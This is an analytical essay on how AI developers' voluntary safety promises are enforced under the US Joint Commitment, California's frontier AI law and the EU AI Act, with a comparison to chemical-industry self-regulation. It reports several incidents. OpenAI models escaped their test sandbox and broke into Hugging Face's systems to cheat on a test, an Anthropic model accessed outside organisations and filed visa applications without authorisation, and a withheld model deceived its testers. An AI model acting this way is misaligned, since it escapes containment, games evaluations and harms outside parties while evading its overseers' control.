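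OpenAI had promised only to work towards sharing information, so it could still say that it had kept its word. It became more open afterwards, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The 2023 promise probably wasn't the main reason for the change, because it had been in force throughout. Public alarm and the prospect of legislation had both grown over the summer.

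### Two promises that seem to have held

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's published framework commits it to assess models before release and withhold those whose risks it can't adequately control. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), also reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

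Holding back a flagship model is better evidence than a published policy, because it costs money and a careless company would be less willing to do it. But it doesn't show that the promise caused the decision. Duball describes company emails, obtained by The New York Times, in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing months before a serious security breach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that they dismissed internal warnings. OpenAI had a written safety framework both then and when it held the model back. By September, though, it was under far more scrutiny, and it says it had also made its release requirements stricter.

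OpenAI also had a financial reason for caution. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The framework may still have mattered inside the company by giving safety staff a standard to cite, but outsiders can't separate its influence from that of reputation and expected regulation.

Anthropic's dealings with the outside evaluator METR are the other encouraging case. The February 2026 policy that dropped the pause also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast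 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take part of METR's judgement on trust. But they learned that an outside body with inside access disagreed with the company, which they wouldn't have learned from a press release. They also have much more reason for confidence than if METR published only praise.

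Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's findings may have prompted the statement, as may securities law, since investors can bring claims against a company that plays down a known risk in such a filing. The promise to allow outside review created the opportunity for a correction, and the share offering made it riskier for Anthropic to ignore one.

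### The Joint Commitment in full

The summer's security incidents were also the background to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The other signatories are Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

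The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
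2. **An internal team.** The company gives a team the power to ensure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

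The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps regardless.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit, send it to the government or stop work on a dangerous model. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board ignored it, the company would have broken its fourth promise, but the public might never hear of it. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

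This text is at least public. Three weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the White House to release another voluntary framework, which covered government review of frontier models and supported an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to the confidential process. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept commitments made in such a process.

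### A task force and five deadlines

In October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, were to lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

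The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published these, as Stan reports:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
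| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

Dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. The later tasks are less demanding, since each company sets its own minimum standards and can satisfy the last line merely by aiming to hold a committee meeting. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors start work up to a month before the standards are due, and the committees may meet to review compliance before any auditor has reported.

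News reports disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. "Nonbinding" fits better, because setting a date for a voluntary promise doesn't create a legal duty to keep it.

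### Defenders and critics of the accord

Most defenders of the accord presented it as a first step. Zuckerberg said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, who has campaigned for slower frontier development, called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open.

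Trump's defence was that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it hard to examine them. But complexity is a reason to give inspectors more access and expertise, and the accord's third layer assumes that outsiders can do the job. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI, but that doesn't deal with a developer whose own model breaks into a computer system during a test. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies.

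Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected self-regulation, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' decisions. The people who would have to punish the companies also have political ties to them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes a threat of punishment from the White House less credible, though this doesn't prove that it influenced the accord.

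Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluators can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She said outside testing also needs standards of measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix any faults found. The accord includes a promise to fix faults and assigns responsibilities inside the company, but it provides neither common standards nor a way to tell outsiders about failed checks.

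Some signatories had backed stronger arrangements that month. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI was supporting a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to accept outside evaluators within their development process. Amodei had called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could verify whether companies kept their commitments. Either proposal would have made a breach easier to detect than an audit that the company commissions and may keep private. The accord's weaker terms suggest that it records what six rivals and the White House could all accept.

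### Legal routes against a broken promise

Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, but general laws on honesty can apply to what companies say about their voluntary promises. California has gone further by giving some of those promises legal force.

| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | The FTC | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them |
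| Securities fraud | Investors | A materially false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, on which they relied and lost money |
| Suit based on the promise | Someone who relied on it | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | The developer broke its own published framework, misled people about it or missed another duty in the law |

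The FTC has the easiest burden of proof in one respect, because it doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test all its models, then releases one they didn't test. The FTC would have a good case if customers cared about the testing. The case would be much weaker if the developer had announced before the release that it was ending outside tests, since later customers would have known.

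In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not established through these inquiries that either company deceived anyone. The agency's chairman also helps to lead the task force that negotiates with both companies, so he knows what they have promised. But he may be reluctant to antagonise them, because the task force needs their cooperation.

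When the FTC first succeeds against a company, it usually gets an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. This process can make a loose promise enforceable, but Facebook's penalty came seven years after the order.

Investors have to prove more. They must show that the company made a false statement, that it knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the falsehood caused their loss, so a fall in the share price after an accident isn't enough by itself. People who buy shares in a public offering generally don't have to prove intent if the registration documents contained a material misstatement.

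Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Duball adds that the company mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings inform investors and also protect the company, because a buyer who could have read about a danger can't easily claim that the company hid it.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company, though the standard is high. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by having no system for monitoring a central risk or by knowingly ignoring warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a case proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a deadly outbreak of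 listeria. The Joint Commitment's fourth layer could help shareholders bring such cases, because members of a committee that receives auditors' reports can't easily say that they didn't know about a fault.

Everyone else would have difficulty connecting the promise with the harm. Someone hurt in a cyberattack that used an AI model probably never read the developer's safety framework, so they can't say they relied on it. They could sue for negligence instead and use the framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but a court wouldn't have to accept the company's own policy as the legal standard.

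Claimants may have more success with a law that doesn't depend on a promise. OpenAI faces a class action over its model's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Duball reports that the claimants rely on California's computer-fraud statute and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. A win would show that AI developers can be liable for break-ins by their models, but it wouldn't establish that courts will enforce developers' safety pledges.

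### California's law on developers' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making voluntary promises binding. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, without having to show that a customer relied on the framework or an investor lost money.

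The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because many breaches would be visible only from inside the company.

The Act requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, which would have given Google a firmer deadline in 2025. Calling the model "experimental" might not have exempted Google, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to others. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could still argue that a public trial was a form of evaluation.

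The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects, so it might well have fallen outside all these categories even if it had happened in California.

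The maximum fine is small for the companies concerned. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, 30,000 times the maximum for one violation. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably deter such a company more than the fine. Duball notes that Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, so even this protection might not last.

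### Vague wording and the right to revise

Under all these laws, a claimant has to show that the company's conduct contradicted its words. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's ethics code. The court held that such a code is inherently aspirational, so publishing it didn't amount to saying that everyone at the company was following it. A claim based on a promise that "prudence" will guide development would probably fail too. A claimant would have a stronger case if a company falsely said that a named auditor had examined a particular model in May, because that is a statement of fact.

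Even detailed frameworks can be interpreted in different ways. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, according to Fortune. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high". The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

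An attorney general who took up such a case would have to persuade a judge that the stricter reading was correct, against the developer's own account of what it meant when it wrote the sentence. The developer could also weaken the sentence to avoid future cases. California requires it to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but no one has to accept the justification. From then on, the developer has to follow only the weaker version.

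A developer can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. Two months later it removed the commitment to pause from that policy, which it had kept separate from its legal duties. Signatories of the Joint Commitment have the same choice. If a company covered by the law promised in its California framework to use an outside auditor every year, the attorney general could act when it failed to hire one. If the promise appears only in the Joint Commitment, he can act only if the company misleads people about it.

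## The EU code in use since 2025

Anthropic could omit its promise to pause from the document that California enforces. A developer has less freedom to leave commitments out in the EU, because its main duties come from the AI Act and apply whether or not it signs the GPAI Code. Signing changes how the developer shows that it meets those duties and how the AI Office supervises it.

### What signing does in law

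Article 53 of the Act requires every provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market) to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incidents and security for models with systemic risk. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard for meeting a law, both articles let a provider "rely on" a code of practice under Article 56 to show that it complies. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance".

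A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code. The practical benefit of signing is more modest. For signatories, the European Commission explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it would "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code". A signatory therefore knows roughly what officials will ask about, while other companies have to explain a method of their own. The Commission's guidelines also promise signatories more trust and warn the rest to expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

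Nothing in the Act exempts companies that sign the code from penalties, although it is often claimed that signing gives them immunity. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine any provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act. It also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting the fine, which would be pointless if the Commission couldn't fine signatories. The article doesn't require a smaller fine for signatories.

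Signing the code makes it easier to show that a company reported a serious incident too late. The Act requires companies to report these incidents "without undue delay", and a company could argue for some time about what that means. Signatories have accepted deadlines in days, so an official would have much less to prove against one that reported a cyberattack after three weeks.

### Who signed and who refused

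By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

The European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names in April. Eight little-known organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, have since disappeared from it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission's page doesn't explain the departures. Some of the eight may have found that they didn't provide a general-purpose model and so had no duties that the code could help them meet. Whatever the reason, the number of signatories has always been a poor measure of the code's reach.

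Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. When it signed in July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta signed none of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Nvidia, which signed the Joint Commitment in the United States, isn't on the EU's list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

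Signing the code is only loosely related to other measures of how careful a company is. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, Mistral, which signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, both got an F, while Meta, which didn't sign, got a D+. The index covers much that isn't in the code, but the grades are a reason not to treat a signature as a sign of quality.

Meta has signed a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Around half were small or recently established companies, and some signatories, such as Lufthansa and Getty Images, use AI rather than build it. The labelling code requires much less than the GPAI Code's safety chapter, which probably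 explains why many more organisations signed it.

### A year without sanctions

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, the AI Office collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies about how to better assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says that they will continue and may intensify now that it has stronger tools.

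In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes supervision in this period as "very cooperative". His account is useful because he dealt with the officials, but a company's representative and the public may want different things from a supervisor.

The talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the companies changed as a result. They can check compliance with one duty, because Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Many provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some companies also ignored informal questions about copyright. The poor compliance with the publication duty fits the race models' prediction that detection accomplishes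 little without a penalty. However, some companies may have been unsure how much detail to give, or may have had more time because their models were already on the market when the duties began.

### What the AI Office can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It doesn't have to use them in order, but using each of the first three tends to make the next easier to use.

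| Article | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | For any provider of a general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through a programming interface or to the source code | When the information is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When officials find non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
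| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million ceiling matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of anything larger comes to more. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. California's maximum, by comparison, is $1 million for each violation. Article 101 as adopted sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for withholding information or access, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for those offences, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, which doesn't match the adopted text.

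Under Article 93, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to do anything. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities have long settled cases this way. A company that promised the White House it would use outside testers could later drop the practice and face only criticism, but it could be fined for doing so if the Commission had made the same promise binding under Article 93.

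The AI Office has also opened channels for information that companies might not volunteer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. These tools partly make up for the code's weak provisions on whistleblowers. An employee in California can now report a skipped test to the AI Office, but the tool adds nothing to her existing legal protection from dismissal.

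The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendments clarified and widened the AI Office's supervisory role. When a company builds both a model and a product based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now supervises the product too.

### The first requests for information

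On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. A company that doesn't reply risks a fine for not replying only after it receives a second request.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv without naming the companies. Officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models, including physically, from theft by people or by an AI. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Officials sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the training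 summary or had ignored informal requests.

Virkkunen said that not every developer of an advanced model got the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. So a company that cooperates in the informal talks may avoid a formal request. This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, but the talks are confidential, so the public can't tell whether a company satisfied the officials or only kept talking to them.

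By October the AI Office was also asking about specific accidents. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems carried out cyberattacks. That summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but officials judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen's October description of the questions closely matches what she said in August, so some may have been the same requests.

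In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

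OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, but this has not prevented scrutiny from the AI Office. They are the only developers known to face repeated questions about safety incidents, and they are the most likely targets of a first investigation.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of two of its models, including its flagship, Sol. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, the models got out of the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They did this to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

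Signatories of the code commit to assessing four risks in every case, including loss of control over AI and cyberattacks, so OpenAI had committed to plan for roughly this kind of event. It is less clear whether the Act covered the breach, because Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing reporting by The New York Times, says the breach "fell into a murky area for enforcement". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

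The argument for excluding the breach is simple. The models were under test, and lawmakers wanted to leave research alone until it produced something for sale. There are at least three replies:

- The exclusion covers only what happens before release. If either model was already on the EU market, a further test of it wasn't testing before release.
- Some duties plainly start earlier. A company must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act can't be indifferent to everything that precedes a launch.
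- The exclusion itself has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real.

The last of these is the weakest, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The first depends on release dates and could settle the question for one model but not the other. Signatories have also agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover the test laboratory, that part of the code is voluntary, much like the American commitments.

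The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, so a break-in that exposes some data but does little lasting damage may not have to be reported. The code's list is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which a signatory must report within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

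Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a corporate blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Herbosch and Bastians write that OpenAI disclosed it to both the AI Office and the public. Both accounts could be right if the blog post came first, or if Benifei didn't know about a confidential report to officials. In either case, the AI Office learned of the breach from OpenAI rather than detecting it itself.

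In a second case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have broken the rule or may have read it correctly, and the AI Office hasn't publicly said which. Until it does, developers have to guess the threshold, and one that would rather not report can assume its incident falls below it.

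### How officials clarify a vague measure

Some of the code's measures are vaguer than its reporting deadlines. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to assign responsibility for systemic risk, provide "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment.

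The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. This measure requires a company to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its safety framework:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk, typically through a board committee.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks of particular models, usually as the executive in charge of the work that creates them.
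- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners and keeping watch on them, for example as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance:** checking independently that the arrangements are adequate, and telling the board, for example as head of internal audit.

The report uses the usual methods of EU legal interpretation to work out what the measure requires. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles of proportionality, under which a duty shouldn't be more burdensome than its aim justifies, and *effet utile*, under which a reader should prefer an interpretation that makes the rule effective.

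Suppose a company makes its head of product responsible both for a model's risks and for assurance that those risks are under control. The code names ownership and assurance separately, which suggests that they are different jobs. Combining them would also undermine the purpose of assurance, since a check is worth little when people check their own work. Proportionality might still allow a company with 30 employees to combine some of the roles, provided that nobody audits their own decisions. A company with thousands of employees would find it hard to justify this on grounds of size.

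The report then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the comparison to set priorities for each measure and draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. An official can use such a checklist to ask a company who holds each role. This is progress in an area where Stelling and colleagues had found most safety frameworks weak.

The clarification came more than 15 months after the code, and signatories had to make their own guesses in the meantime. It can't amend the code, and only the EU's courts can give a final ruling on what the Act requires. A company can also fill every required role and still always overrule its risk officer, which is presumably why the code mentions culture as well. Culture is much harder to measure, and the report covers that part of the code in less depth.

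### Signs that companies have changed

Several developers published fuller safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which is one sign of change. On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the coming enforcement, but California's law was already in force and may also have influenced it. OpenAI's own account of its compliance also can't establish that it complied.

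The code's model reports might be better evidence, but they go to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. Without revealing anything sensitive, the office could publish totals, such as how many reports arrived on time and how many it sent back, which would help outsiders more than additional company blog posts.

OpenAI's handling of two breaches offers a rough comparison. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach only three months after it happened. One difference is the law. In July 2025 only the EU and China required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Commission has also published a reporting template, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so OpenAI knew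 where to send a report and what to include.

This comparison is limited evidence. Hugging Face was a well-known victim that could have gone public itself, which gave OpenAI another reason to be prompt, and OpenAI may have discovered the Medicare breach late. The missing RubyGems report also shows that a duty to report doesn't always produce a report. But the comparison involves the same company in the same summer, so differences between careful and careless developers can't explain the result, as they might in most comparisons of signatories with other companies.

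### Too few staff, or too little time

Stan reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. Two months later, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to Uuk's summary. The code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time, which would leave about three to eight officials for each company. These officials have to understand models that change every few months, and the developers have far more engineers. Christoph writes that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

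Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. His criticism carries some weight because he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president. In November Pour Demain and other groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They added that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, including safety test results.

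The complaint about verification seems stronger than the complaint about speed. Using a power within three weeks of gaining it is quick for a public authority. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come around the end of 2028. Whether this is acceptable depends on how fast the danger grows, and two years is a long time when a developer can release several generations of models in a single year.

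The first four months of enforcement show that the AI Office will use its mildest power on signatories and will ask again when the answers are inadequate. There is no public sign yet that it has evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a company to change anything or imposed a fine. So outsiders, including companies deciding how much to spend on safety, don't know whether it would take a popular model off the market against the wishes of the company and perhaps of the US government. The record also can't show whether the code has prevented any harm. The breaches of July 2026 happened while the code was in use, but before anyone could punish a company for ignoring it.

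A formal investigation would supply some of the missing evidence. To find against either company over its escaped models, the Commission would have to decide whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, and the company could challenge that decision in the EU's courts. If the courts ruled that testing is exempt, the code's promises about models in development would be purely voluntary.

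## Evidence from chemicals, clothing factories and online disinformation

AI developers have made safety promises to governments only since 2023, and the AI Office has had its full powers for four months. Chemical makers, clothing brands and social media companies have made comparable promises for much longer. In chemicals and clothing, researchers can also estimate what membership changed by comparing members with the many firms and factories that stayed outside the schemes, whereas AI has no good comparison group.

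### Chemical makers that checked themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole American chemical industry lost public support. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failings of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme on safety, health and the environment, and required all its members to take part.

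The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices and were far more detailed than the White House commitments of 2023, but they set no limit on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the duty of "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

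Since 1987, US law has required larger plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. In their 2000 study, King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, perhaps because they wanted advice or protection from criticism. The usual worry about AI pledges is the opposite, that the careful companies sign. Members then failed to catch up. In one comparison, non-members' yearly rate of pollution reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2.

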